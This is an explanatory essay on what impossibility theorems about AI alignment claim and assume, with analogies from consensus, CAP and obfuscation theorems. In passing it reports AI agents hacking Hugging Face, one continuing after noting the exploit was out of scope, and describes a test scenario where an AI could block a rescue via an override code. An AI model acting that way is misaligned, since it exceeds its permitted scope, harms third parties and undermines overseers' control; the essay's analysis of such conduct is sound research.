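# Impossibility theorems about AI alignment and what they must assume to be informative

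## What would a theorem that alignment is impossible claim?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Today's systems acquire most of their behaviour through training, which can instil goals or habits that nobody intended. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can do, and for superintelligence, which would do that work far better than any person. Many researchers think alignment is hard, and some claim to have proved that it is impossible.

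An impossibility theorem proves that nothing in a stated class meets a stated set of requirements. A chessboard puzzle has the same structure. Two opposite corner squares are removed, and the puzzle is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. The class is every way of laying the dominoes, and the requirement is that they cover each square exactly once. No arrangement works, because every domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This argument rules out every arrangement without checking them one by one.

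The result is also narrow. Thirty dominoes fit on the same board and leave two squares bare, so the result matters little to someone who would accept a mostly covered board. If the two removed squares have different colours, 31 dominoes cover the rest perfectly. An impossibility theorem is informative if it rules out something a person might reasonably try to build, check or demand, and whether it does depends on small details of the class and the requirements.

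In a theorem about alignment, the class, called the model class, is a set of AI systems, such as all computer programs or all neural networks of a given size. The requirements include a formal condition, called the alignment property, that replaces the word "aligned".

### Checking a system

Many of the theorems are about checking whether a system is aligned rather than building an aligned one. A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and either approves it as having the alignment property or rejects it. The verifier is sound if it never approves a system that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every system that has it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every system, as is completeness alone by approving every system.

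A question is decidable if a single algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. A verifier that always stops and is both sound and complete would therefore decide the alignment property. The standard undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, known as the halting problem. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no algorithm answers this for all programs.

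A question can be undecidable only over an infinite class of programs, because a table of answers can decide any finite class. Undecidability therefore doesn't apply to a single program, for which either the algorithm "print yes" or the algorithm "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. It is also a worst-case result, which means it shows that every algorithm fails on some programs in the class, but not how common those programs are.

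### Four claims behind one slogan

"Alignment is impossible" can mean at least four things. To state them, let C be the model class and let A(s) mean that system s has the alignment property. M is a set of methods for making systems, and m(x) is the system that method m produces from a starting point x, such as a goal, a budget and some data. V is the set of all sound verifiers that always stop. T is an accepted set of axioms and proof rules that proves only true statements about alignment.

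| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existence | Every system in the class lacks the alignment property. | ∀s ∈ C: ¬A(s) |
| Production | Every method has some starting point from which it yields a system that is not aligned. | ∀m ∈ M ∃x: ¬A(m(x)) |
| Recognition | Every sound verifier fails to approve some aligned system. | ∀v ∈ V ∃s ∈ C: A(s) ∧ v(s) ≠ yes |
| Certification | For every system in the class, no proof from the accepted axioms shows that it is aligned. | ∀s ∈ C ¬∃p: p proves A(s) in T |

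The non-existence claim implies the production and certification claims, because if no aligned system exists, no method can produce one and no trustworthy proof can certify one. But non-existence makes the recognition claim false. A verifier that rejects everything would then be sound and complete, because there would be no aligned system for it to reject by mistake.

A theorem that no algorithm recognises every aligned system in a class implies that the class contains infinitely many aligned systems. If there were only finitely many, a verifier could recognise them all by checking a list. The aligned systems may be useless, such as programs that do nothing.

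The order of the quantifiers matters here too. Under the recognition claim, every sound verifier misses some aligned system, but different verifiers can miss different systems. No aligned system escapes every sound verifier, because a verifier that approves only that system is sound.

The recognition claim also does not imply the production or certification claims. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that one can still enumerate a set of provably aligned systems by building them from a finite number of operations already proved aligned. They recommend making alignment a guarantee of the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. Being able to enumerate such a set does not establish whether it would contain any powerful systems.

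If the certification claim is true, aligned systems might still exist, and a method might produce them every time, without anyone being able to prove it. There could even be a verifier that is right about every system, as long as nobody could prove that it was.

The production claim is equivalent to the non-existence claim if M contains every possible algorithm and alignment does not depend on the starting point. In that case, if even one aligned system exists, the method "ignore the starting point and output that system" always succeeds. A production theorem therefore differs from a non-existence theorem only if it restricts the methods, for instance to training on human ratings, or makes alignment relative to the starting point, for instance to the goals of the customer who ordered the system. In the second case, there might be a suitable system for each customer even though no single method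 finds one for every customer.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no verifier for very expressive AGI systems can meet three conditions at once: it never passes an unsafe system, it passes every safe one, and it finishes in a practical amount of time. For a fixed system, this is the recognition claim with a limit on computing resources. The result is compatible with a fast verifier that never passes an unsafe system but rejects many safe ones, which might be enough for a cautious developer.

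Pessimism about alignment does not have to rest on any of the four claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a well-known list of reasons to expect catastrophe, says that none of it concerns anything "impossible in principle". He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that nobody has one. His position is closest to the production claim with M restricted to the methods people will find in time, but that is a forecast about research, which no theorem could establish.

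### A prize for a proof

The LessWrong post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, by a user named Jeffs, shows how easily people confuse these claims. Jeffs recalled the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and imagined a world in which it would but nobody had checked. To avoid the same omission with AI, Jeffs proposed an "Impossibility X-Prize" of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible, with terms that included sufficient definitions of "alignment" and "AGI". Jeffs thought a clear enough proof would greatly help those who want to regulate companies and influence states.

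One commenter doubted that any such proof exists, arguing that simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed would produce an aligned superintelligence. This objection addresses the non-existence claim. Jeffs granted that alignment is possible at some level ("Functioning thermostats are aligned") and restated the goal as proving that nobody can guarantee alignment "all the way up", at ever higher levels of intelligence. That is close to the certification claim. Jeffs wondered whether this changed the original claim. It did, because the new claim allows that someone could build an aligned superintelligence without being able to guarantee its alignment.

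Another participant expected a proof to resemble the halting problem. A user named Dweomite replied that no algorithm solves the halting problem in general, but it is easy to prove that many specific programs halt, and nearly all useful software is in that easier group. "We don't need a fully-general alignment tester; we just need one aligned AI," Dweomite wrote. To stop alignment, a theorem would have to show that "you can't prove any positive case", which is a much stronger result than "you can't prove every case". In the terms used here, Dweomite's point is that the recognition claim does not imply the certification claim. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* makes a version of the same point about calculators. No general algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary system will behave like a calculator, but that is no reason to think a particular calculator is unpredictable.

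Dweomite added that no problem with such a strong negative result came to mind. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes one, which Gregory Chaitin proved about Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that for any sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds L, although all but finitely many strings do exceed it. If such proofs existed, a small program could search for the first one and print the string it concerns. For large L, that program would be shorter than L, which contradicts the proof it found. So "no positive case" theorems are possible, but the thread contains no argument that a proof of alignment would lead to a similar contradiction.

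The participant who had raised the halting problem attempted something like this, conjecturing that no program general enough to understand and change itself can guarantee that it will keep to a given set of values. Somebody answered with a trivial program that repeatedly alters its own source code and then restores it, provably within tight limits. The first participant said this didn't refute the conjecture, just as a halting test for one narrow class of programs doesn't refute Turing. Dweomite replied that such a test does refute the stronger claim about halting that would be analogous to alignment being impossible. This seems right if the model class is all self-modifying programs. If the class contains only generally intelligent ones, the trivial program is not a counterexample, and the conjecture is neither refuted nor proved.

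Another commenter listed four things "impossible" might mean: (1) an aligned system is impossible; (2) a provably aligned system is impossible; (3) no general deterministic algorithm determines whether an arbitrary system is aligned; (4) an unaligned system is possible. By analogy with the halting problem, the commenter judged the first two obviously false and the other two true. The analogy shows that the third statement can be true while the first two are false, but not that the first two are false for powerful systems, since nobody in the thread produced such a system with a proof that it is aligned. Someone else asked why the third would matter, given that people every day write and use software that has to halt.

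Commenters also disagreed about what a proof would be worth. A user named dr_s thought a rigorous, peer-reviewed proof would help against people who dismiss the danger as science fiction. Another commenter replied that those people would dismiss the proof's assumptions instead, and imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the assumptions do not apply to his company's system. Jeffs called the objection valid and asked how a proof could avoid applying only to a toy problem. Mitchell_Porter suggested rewarding demonstrations of difficulty as well, since an outright proof was very unlikely. Jeffs also agreed that a disproof should win the prize.

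About two years later, Jeffs returned to the thread and accepted Dweomite's point that most disaster scenarios involve someone launching a system without mathematical assurance anyway, but maintained that a proof would at least stop companies from promising guarantees. Jeffs also asked, more precisely, whether a computational procedure with full access to a system's architecture, parameters and training history can extract the complete criteria by which the system will choose its actions, over all possible inputs. If not, Jeffs argued, nobody can know what the system will do under all conditions, so nobody can verify that it is safe, and a ban on superintelligence should be permanent.

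Two steps in this chain fail. First, even if no procedure can analyze every system, one may still work for a particular system, which is Dweomite's objection again. Second, safety may require much less than the complete criteria. For example, an engineer can prove that a motor never exceeds a certain speed without predicting its speed at each moment.

### What the existing theorems deny

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than forty limits relevant to AI from mathematics, physics, economics and AI safety, and marked which have proofs. They sort the limits by mechanism and see each mechanism as a mismatch in size between two things, such as finite evidence and infinitely many hypotheses.

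Deduction covers limits on what proof or computation can establish with certainty, such as the theorems of Gödel and Turing. The recognition claim usually belongs here, as does the containment result that one cannot always recognise a superintelligence's harmful intent in advance. Indistinguishability arises when different inner structures produce the same observations. For example, someone who learns only that two numbers add up to ten cannot work out which numbers they are, however often they hear the total. Induction covers limits that arise because many models fit any finite experience. The basic results here are the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems. According to the survey, this limit weakens once the problems have some structure. Tradeoffs are cases where several desirable properties cannot hold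 together, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules. These results have the form of the non-existence claim, but they exclude only a rule with every listed property, and a rule with most of them may still exist. Intractability covers problems that are solvable in principle but take too much time, memory or human attention.

The survey reports that some theorems are too specific or carry implicit assumptions that limit their application. The plainest case is a proof by Yampolskiy, one of the survey's two authors, that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence. The proof rules out only "explicit control", in which the system takes expressed wishes literally, and it works by constructing commands that refer to themselves paradoxically. The survey notes that the same proof would show that nobody can control another human being, or even themselves, which is a good reason to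 suspect its definition of control. A second theorem holds that nobody can predict precisely and consistently what a smarter system will do. Its proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough. A third result holds that some decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, but it treats an explanation as a mathematical proof, which is not what most people mean when they ask for an explanation.

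Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive theorems, which they consider the most damning for AI safety, rule out 100% guarantees, while probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. The claim about 100% guarantees conflates two arguments. The first is undecidability, which rules out a procedure that is right about every system but not a perfect proof about one well-chosen system. The second is that people do not know the axioms of the physical world, so a proof about a program is never fully a proof about the machine that runs it. This second argument applies to every particular system, but it applies equally to bridges and aircraft, which people certify anyway.

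The second half is more hopeful than its evidence warrants. It relies on a result by the physicist David Wolpert, whose limits on inference weaken when the model includes chance. That makes a probabilistic guarantee conceivable but doesn't provide one for any powerful AI. Dweomite had argued earlier on LessWrong that, in practice, a proof that certainty is impossible is unlikely to stop a developer who believes the system is aligned with a probability of 99.9%. The deductive theorems don't address whether that probability is justified.

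## Can alignment be defined precisely enough to prove anything about it?

One objection to every theorem about alignment is that no formal condition A(s) can be the right one, because people disagree about what alignment is.

News coverage of a single announcement gave different definitions of alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose misbehaviour by its models. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI treats behaviour as misaligned if it is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explained alignment as making sure a system does what is best for humans. A model that obeys its owner's instruction to sell loans to people who cannot repay them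 may be aligned in the first sense but is misaligned in the second.

One participant in *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* thought that arguments about AI risk would stay qualitative until people agreed on formal definitions of AGI and alignment. Another worried that even with a proof about a formal property, the property might have little to do with what people mean by "alignment", such as whether the system might wipe out humanity.

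### Aligned with what?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI could be aligned with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose Maria tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Rome for a Tuesday meeting, and the cheapest flight lands after the meeting. An assistant aligned with her instructions books it anyway, while one aligned with her intentions picks a flight that arrives in time. Her past bookings might reveal that she always pays extra to fly direct. It might be in her interest to join by video and get some sleep, and her values might include flying less.

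In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses these competing targets to argue that alignment is not well defined. He separates three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people actually want, and coping with a target that changes. Even a narrow target requires contestable choices. In one well-known attempt to remove gender bias from a language system, researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required judging that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

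These problems are real, but they do not rule out theorems. They show that alignment is a relation between a system and a target, just as "taller" is a relation between two people. The formal condition should therefore be A(s, t), meaning that system s is aligned with target t. A theorem can fix one target or cover every target in a stated set, and in the second case people need not agree on which target is best. In the next part of his paper, Großmann similarly supposes that someone has specified a target and argues that general guarantees of meeting it would still be unavailable.

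A definition of alignment must also specify when people's values are measured, because those values change. Großmann points out that views on gender and acceptable speech have shifted within decades, and that AI systems may change what people want, which he calls "performative target shift". If a system only has to match people's values at the moment it acts, it could satisfy the definition by persuading them to approve of whatever it does. If it has to match their values at launch, it will keep applying views they have since abandoned. Both conditions are precise enough to prove theorems about, but neither is obviously what people want.

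Some philosophers would use a procedure to choose what AI should be aligned with. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he presents an account, developed with Geoff Keeling, in which the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. He objects that aligning AI with human intentions gives too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and fails to justify the system's behaviour to them. Großmann finds relying on a fair process more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but replies that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Gordon Dai and Yunze Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives without resolving them. Großmann similarly replies that managing them still requires value judgments.

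Both replies are reasonable, but they concern which target to choose. Once someone has described a process exactly, its output is a target like any other, and a theorem can be about systems aligned with it even if people disagree about whether the process was fair.

### Misalignment in hindsight

Großmann also worries that misalignment can be used to explain any failure. A user's "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. This makes it easy to decide after a disaster that the system went against the user's real intention. If every bad outcome counts as misalignment, no observation can refute that explanation.

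He illustrates this with the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Suppose an AI system had invented it in 2000. Judged by the knowledge and intentions of the time, the system might well have been aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same system would count as misaligned under a criterion based on eventual consequences, although nothing about it had changed. The criterion also doesn't specify when to stop counting consequences.

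A theorem based on such a criterion would be easy to prove but of little value. Nobody in 2000 could have determined whether the system was aligned, or whether a human inventor was, but only because nobody could have foreseen the next few decades.

Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance. He compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. Researchers already do this in some cases. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, includes written criteria for judging a scenario in which an AI can prevent a person's rescue by entering an override code. The AI's behaviour counts as harmful if it understood what the code would do and used it anyway, but not if it thought the code would send help, even though the person dies in both cases. Applying the criteria still requires inferring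 from a transcript what the AI understood, which may be hard.

Großmann's own introduction contains another example of behavior that can be called misaligned without hindsight. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He quotes one agent, which wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because other agents were doing it.

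### Proving something without a full definition

A more general reply to the objection is that proving alignment impossible doesn't require a full definition of it, only a necessary condition that can't be met. Similarly, a house buyer who can't define a good house may still know that it must have a roof, and can then rule out a street where no house has one.

The same reasoning works for alignment. Let D be a necessary condition for alignment, which means that every aligned system has D. If no system in the model class has D, no system in the class is aligned:

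- ∀s ∈ C: A(s) → D(s)
- ∀s ∈ C: ¬D(s)
- therefore ∀s ∈ C: ¬A(s)

People who disagree about alignment can all accept the conclusion, as long as D follows from each of their definitions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes the related argument that when groups set different targets for AI, the prerequisites that do not depend on the target become more important.

Showing that alignment is possible instead takes a sufficient condition, one that guarantees alignment. A roof does not make a house good, so proving that there is a good house on the street takes a complete list of requirements. To convince people who define alignment differently, the condition must be sufficient under each of their definitions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proving that a system meets a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Such a proof establishes that the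 system is safe only if the specification covers everything that safety requires and the model is accurate enough. Großmann likewise calls such guarantees conditional.

"Alignment is impossible" might express any of four claims, and most of them hold for alignment if they hold for D. For example, if every method of building AI sometimes yields a system without D, then every method sometimes yields a misaligned system. If no system can be proved to have D, then no system can be proved to be aligned, provided the accepted axioms imply that every aligned system has D.

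A proof that no algorithm can recognise D in general leaves open whether one can recognise alignment, because a property can be easy to recognise even if it implies an undecidable one. For example, halting is undecidable, but every program without loops or recursion halts, and an algorithm can easily check whether a program has either. This limitation matters because many of the existing theorems are about recognition.

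The typical error in impossibility arguments is to choose a property D that alignment does not require. Proving that no system has D then shows nothing about whether any system is aligned. The opposite error is to choose a D that is too easy to meet. More people will accept a weaker D as necessary, but it is harder to prove that no system has it.

### Must humanity survive?

Human survival looks like a good candidate for D. *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (Remmelt Ellen, 2025) suggests a minimal threshold of this kind. It defines alignment as requiring at least enough control over an AGI's components, as they change over time, to ensure with a probability above some high floor that they don't cause human extinction. This avoids most of the dispute about targets. A system aligned only with its owner's instructions could fail the test, since it would kill everyone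 if ordered to, but few people who ask for alignment want such a system.

"Humanity survives" would be too strong a definition of alignment, because an asteroid could kill everyone despite an aligned AI's best efforts. Ellen avoids this problem by counting only effects that the AGI causes. His requirement of control is more doubtful. If control means that some mechanism detects and corrects dangerous effects, a proof that no such mechanism can work would not rule out a system that never produces those effects.

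The definition also needs a time limit. Suppose an AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, independently of what happened before. The chance that it has not done so after t years is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵗ, which is about 37% after a million years and less than 0.01% after ten million. Without a time limit, any constant risk above zero eventually brings this chance below any minimum above zero that the definition might require.

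But the same arithmetic applies to a world without AI, where asteroids and volcanoes would also eventually wipe out humanity. A commenter in *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* observed that if the outcomes people want are impossible for reasons unrelated to AI, not building AI won't achieve them either. In that case, people should choose a different goal.

A better condition might be that the system adds no more than a stated amount to the risk of extinction over the next thousand years. Nearly everyone would accept this as necessary for alignment, but a switched-off computer satisfies it. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to be restricted to powerful systems and show that every one of them adds too much risk, which would be hard to prove.

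### Must an aligned system always be right?

"Never makes a false claim" is a much worse definition of alignment, although some theorems define safety in a similar way. Someone who misreads a clock and gives the wrong time makes a false claim without being dishonest or wishing anyone harm, and an aligned AI could make the same sort of mistake. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which uses "helpful, honest, and harmless" as its criteria for alignment, calls them "subtle and ambiguous" and predicts that the best behaviour will be a compromise between them, which a requirement of perfect accuracy would not allow.

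It is easy to prove that a system that must answer every question will sometimes make false claims. If it has to predict how a fair coin will land, it will be wrong about half the time, whatever its goals are. If it may decline to answer, it can avoid false claims entirely by staying silent.

Avoiding false claims does not guarantee alignment either, because a system can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. The condition "never says what it believes to be false" is much closer to honesty, but under it the coin example no longer proves anything, because a system that guesses wrongly has not lied.

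### Can anyone specify harm?

Most accounts of alignment include avoiding harm, so a proof that nobody can specify harm would seem to matter for alignment. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls earlier philosophical attempts to explain harm "a mess". It also notes that the European Union's proposed AI law used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, so lawmakers would need a definition.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formal definition of harm. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The person who builds the model supplies the default. Suppose an employer withholds a $1,000 bonus. The employer has caused harm if the default includes the bonus, but not if the default is the worker's ordinary salary.

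*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts causal definitions of harm with a counterfactual one, under which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Suppose a second poisoner would have killed the victim if the first had failed. Under the counterfactual definition, the first poisoner did no harm because the victim would have died anyway, but under a causal definition the poisoning may still count as harm. People can dispute which default to compare against or which definition to use, but the definitions are precise enough to reason with.

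Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can be complete. Let O be the true classification of states of the world as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about whether a state is harmful before consulting the specification. If a quarter of states are harmful, H(O) = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾, or about 0.81 bits. The mutual information I(O; I) is the amount of this uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if harm is external to the specification, then

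I(O; I) < H(O).

The proof sketch is by contradiction. Because O is external, "it contains information not present in I", but a perfect specification would fully determine O.

The first step already assumes the conclusion. Mutual information is defined as I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known. The inequality therefore holds exactly when H(O | I) is greater than zero, meaning that O contains information missing from I. If "external" means this, the theorem is true by definition.

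If "external" means only that something other than the specification determines what is harmful, the theorem is false. Suppose bathwater harms a child exactly when it is hotter than 45°C. That threshold depends on children's skin, not on the water heater's manual, yet a manual that forbids water above 45°C classifies every bath correctly. H(O | I) is therefore 0, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. A map can still be perfectly accurate about a single yes-or-no feature, such as which squares of a grid contain a church.

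Most harms are much harder to specify than hot bathwater, and we may well be unable to specify them completely. But the theorem provides no evidence of that, because it assumes that the information is missing.

Young also proposes testing the framework by measuring H(O) through people's disagreement about which cases are harmful. In Young's example, people label 1,000 decisions about which patients to treat first. Their labels have an entropy of 0.8 bits, and an AI system captures only 0.4 bits. That would show that this system is imperfect, but not that every system must be. The inequality Young offers for testing also uses ≤ instead of <, and that version holds for any two random variables, so no measurement could refute it.

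One version of the theorem is true if it assumes that people disagree. If two doctors disagree about whether the same amputation is harmful, no rule based only on the case can match both of their judgments, and neither can a third doctor.

A separate problem is that the measure of alignment Young derives from the theorem, I(O; I) / H(O), can be higher for a worse specification, although Young takes a higher ratio to mean a better aligned system. A specification that calls every harmful state safe and every safe state harmful scores a perfect 1, because reversing its answers recovers the truth. Suppose again that a quarter of states are harmful. A cautious specification that forbids half of all states, including every harmful one, scores only about 0.38, even though it never permits harm.

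The cautious specification also forbids a third of the harmless states, but it shows that avoiding harm does not require a complete specification. Young seems to accept this, because the paper ends by recommending systems that operate safely despite gaps in their specifications.

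## How can an impossibility theorem be true and still say nothing?

Young's theorem about harm is true on one reading, but only because it assumes that every specification leaves something out. A valid proof can also fail to rule out anything of interest in other ways, and five tests detect most of them. Researchers in computing, cryptography, privacy and physics have found these problems in their own impossibility theorems, which physicists call no-go theorems.

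### Five tests

The circularity test is whether a definition or assumption already contains the conclusion. Suppose someone defines a secure lock as one that nobody can open, and proves that nobody can live in a house with secure locks. The proof is valid, but people who want a secure lock want one that its owner can open. In a sense the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion, so the practical question is whether someone who doubted the conclusion would have any reason to accept the assumption.

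The idle-system test is whether a system that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, satisfies the requirements. A smoke alarm that never sounds gives no false alarms, so a theorem that every smoke alarm gives false alarms is false. Requiring the alarm to detect fires as well can make the theorem true, but whether it is informative depends on how demanding that requirement is. If the alarm must detect every fire the instant it starts, the theorem doesn't rule out any alarm a fire brigade would ask for.

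The slack test is whether an impossibility result still holds once its requirements tolerate small errors. No carpenter can cut a plank exactly one metre long, but this result disappears if an error of a millimetre is allowed, because any carpenter can get that close. Other results remain. No program can shorten every file without losing information, because there are fewer short files than long ones, and tolerating failures barely helps, since a program can shorten fewer than one in 500 of all possible files of a given length by ten bits or more.

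Nearly all possible files are random noise, but people store text and pictures, so they can still compress files every day. The compression theorem therefore passes the slack test but fails the narrowing test, which checks whether a result still holds when the class contains only things that somebody would build or use. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on a site that explains mathematical ideas, gives the example of biology, which doesn't have to solve protein folding in general because it can use proteins that fold reliably. Despite Turing's theorem, Byron Cook at Microsoft worked on Terminator, a system that checks whether programs can hang, and *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) reports that it has had good success. The narrower class still has to contain what people want, though, so a proof that thermostats are safe doesn't help someone who wants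 a superintelligence.

Finally, the overreach test is to check whether the same proof applies to things people rightly trust. Suppose someone argues that no AI can be safe because stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory, and the wrong bit could change any decision. A digital thermostat has a memory too, so the same argument implies that no digital thermostat is safe. This doesn't make the argument invalid. Perhaps people accept the risk from a thermostat only because the worst outcome is a hot room. In that case, the argument against AI depends on how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do, neither of which is part of the proof.

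### Getting computers to agree

Computers often have to agree on a single bit, such as whether to record a bank transfer (1) or cancel it (0). Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol guarantees a decision if even one computer might stop without warning. Their model has no shared clock and no limit on how long a message can take. A computer that receives nothing from another therefore can't determine whether the other has crashed or is just slow.

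A protocol that always decides 0 would produce instant agreement. To exclude it, "Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" requires that both 0 and 1 be possible decisions, perhaps from different starting inputs. The paper's other requirements are also weak. Only one computer ever has to reach a decision, and the protocol only has to work on a network that never loses a message. Weak requirements make an impossibility theorem stronger, because any protocol that met stricter ones would also meet these.

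The proof also uses the clause against always deciding 0. Suppose each set of starting inputs settled the decision in advance. The clause ensures that some sets lead to 0 and others to 1. We can get from the first kind to the second by changing one computer's input at a time, so at some point a change to a single computer's input flips the decision. If that computer crashes before it does anything, the others can't tell the two sets of inputs apart and must decide the same way for both. This is a contradiction, so some starting inputs leave the decision open.

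The proof then shows that whenever the decision is open, the network can deliver the next computer's oldest message, perhaps after some others, so that the decision stays open. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives but no computer ever decides. No computer crashes in this run. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because it means the protocol can't rely on any one computer.

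Fischer and his co-authors did not think this made agreement impossible in practice. They called for more realistic models of timing and weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1, and researchers soon made progress on both.

Michael Ben-Or's 1983 protocol has undecided computers flip coins. As a simplified example, suppose five computers are deadlocked until all five coins match. The chance of a match is 1/16 in each round, so the chance that they are still deadlocked after 100 rounds is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%. An endless run remains possible, but its probability is zero. The 1985 theorem no longer holds if the computers only have to reach a decision with probability 1.

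Another way around the impossibility result is to consider a narrower class of networks. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) considers networks with a maximum delay that nobody knows. The impossibility result doesn't apply to them. A protocol can start with an estimate of the delay and increase it as necessary, as long as a wrong estimate only postpones the decision and never causes a disagreement. The 1985 paper itself contains a third way around the result. If more than half of the computers are working at the start and none of those stops working later, a protocol can guarantee agreement even though nobody knows at first which computers are not working.

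The theorem is still informative. Engineers had noticed that every protocol in use for this problem without timing assumptions seemed to have a period during which one slow machine could hold up all the others indefinitely. After 1985 they knew that no redesign could remove this weakness without adding randomness, adding a clock or changing the problem in some other way.

### A database that always answers

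Large web services keep copies of their data on many machines, and the links between the machines sometimes fail. In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that a service cannot have consistency, availability and partition tolerance at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved a version of this, which became known as the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). In their version, a service is consistent if it behaves as though there were only one copy of the data. It is available if every request to a machine that has not failed eventually gets a response. It tolerates partitions if it keeps both properties however many messages the network loses.

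The proof is short. Suppose a service has machines in London and Tokyo that have lost contact. A customer changes her address through the London machines, which must confirm the change because every request needs a response. Someone in Tokyo then looks up her address. The Tokyo machines must respond too, but they haven't received the change, so they return the old address. A service with only one copy of the data would have returned the new address.

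An idle system can satisfy either consistency or availability alone. A service that ignores all requests never gives an inconsistent answer, and one that always returns the original data is always available. Requiring both properties excludes these two services, but Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, found an idle system that satisfies both definitions. Only machines that have not failed need to respond, so a service that deliberately crashes all its machines counts as available. Gilbert and Lynch had said they were not considering crashes, so this is a loophole in the definition more than a mistake in the proof. Kleppmann closes it by assuming that machines never crash.

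His more serious complaint is that engineers use "availability" differently, usually to mean the proportion of requests that get a valid response in reasonable time. In the theorem, an algorithm is available only if every working machine can answer in every possible situation, so many services with excellent uptime are "unavailable". For example, if one lead machine handles all changes, a customer who can reach only the other machines can't save anything. The definition also sets no deadline, so a service that takes a week to answer each request counts as available.

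Brewer had asked only that almost all requests get a response, and Gilbert and Lynch note that this makes no difference if arbitrary failures can occur. How long the failures last does make a difference. If every partition eventually ends, the service can wait for the end and then answer correctly, because the definition of availability sets no time limit. Kleppmann concludes that the main theorem holds only if partitions can last forever. But in that case, even a much weaker kind of consistency, which requires only that the copies match eventually, is impossible. The main theorem therefore doesn't support the claim people usually cite it for, that a service must give up availability to have strong consistency but not to have weak consistency. Kleppmann's repaired version, which is close to a corollary in the original paper, does separate the two, but he doubts that it is very interesting.

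He prefers to ask how long users must wait when the network is slow, and collects earlier theorems that answer this:

| What the service guarantees | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves like a single, always current copy | Wait for the network | Wait for the network |
| Everyone sees all changes in the same order, possibly late | Immediate | Wait for the network |
| Nobody sees an effect before its cause, such as a reply before the question | Immediate | Immediate |

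In the middle row, a designer can choose to make writes immediate and reads slow instead. These results are also impossibility theorems, because they show that no algorithm can do better, but they concern quantities that designers care about. If the link between London and Tokyo is down for an hour, a service with the strongest guarantee may keep some customers waiting for an hour. A designer who has promised a response within half a second can see from this that the service needs a weaker guarantee.

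### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does its job but nobody can understand how. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2001) studied a strict version of this, in which having the rewritten code must be no more useful than seeing the program's outputs on chosen inputs. The rewritten program must also give the same outputs as the original, since otherwise an obfuscator could hide a program's workings by deleting it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet both requirements for every program. Cryptographers responded by adopting a different definition.

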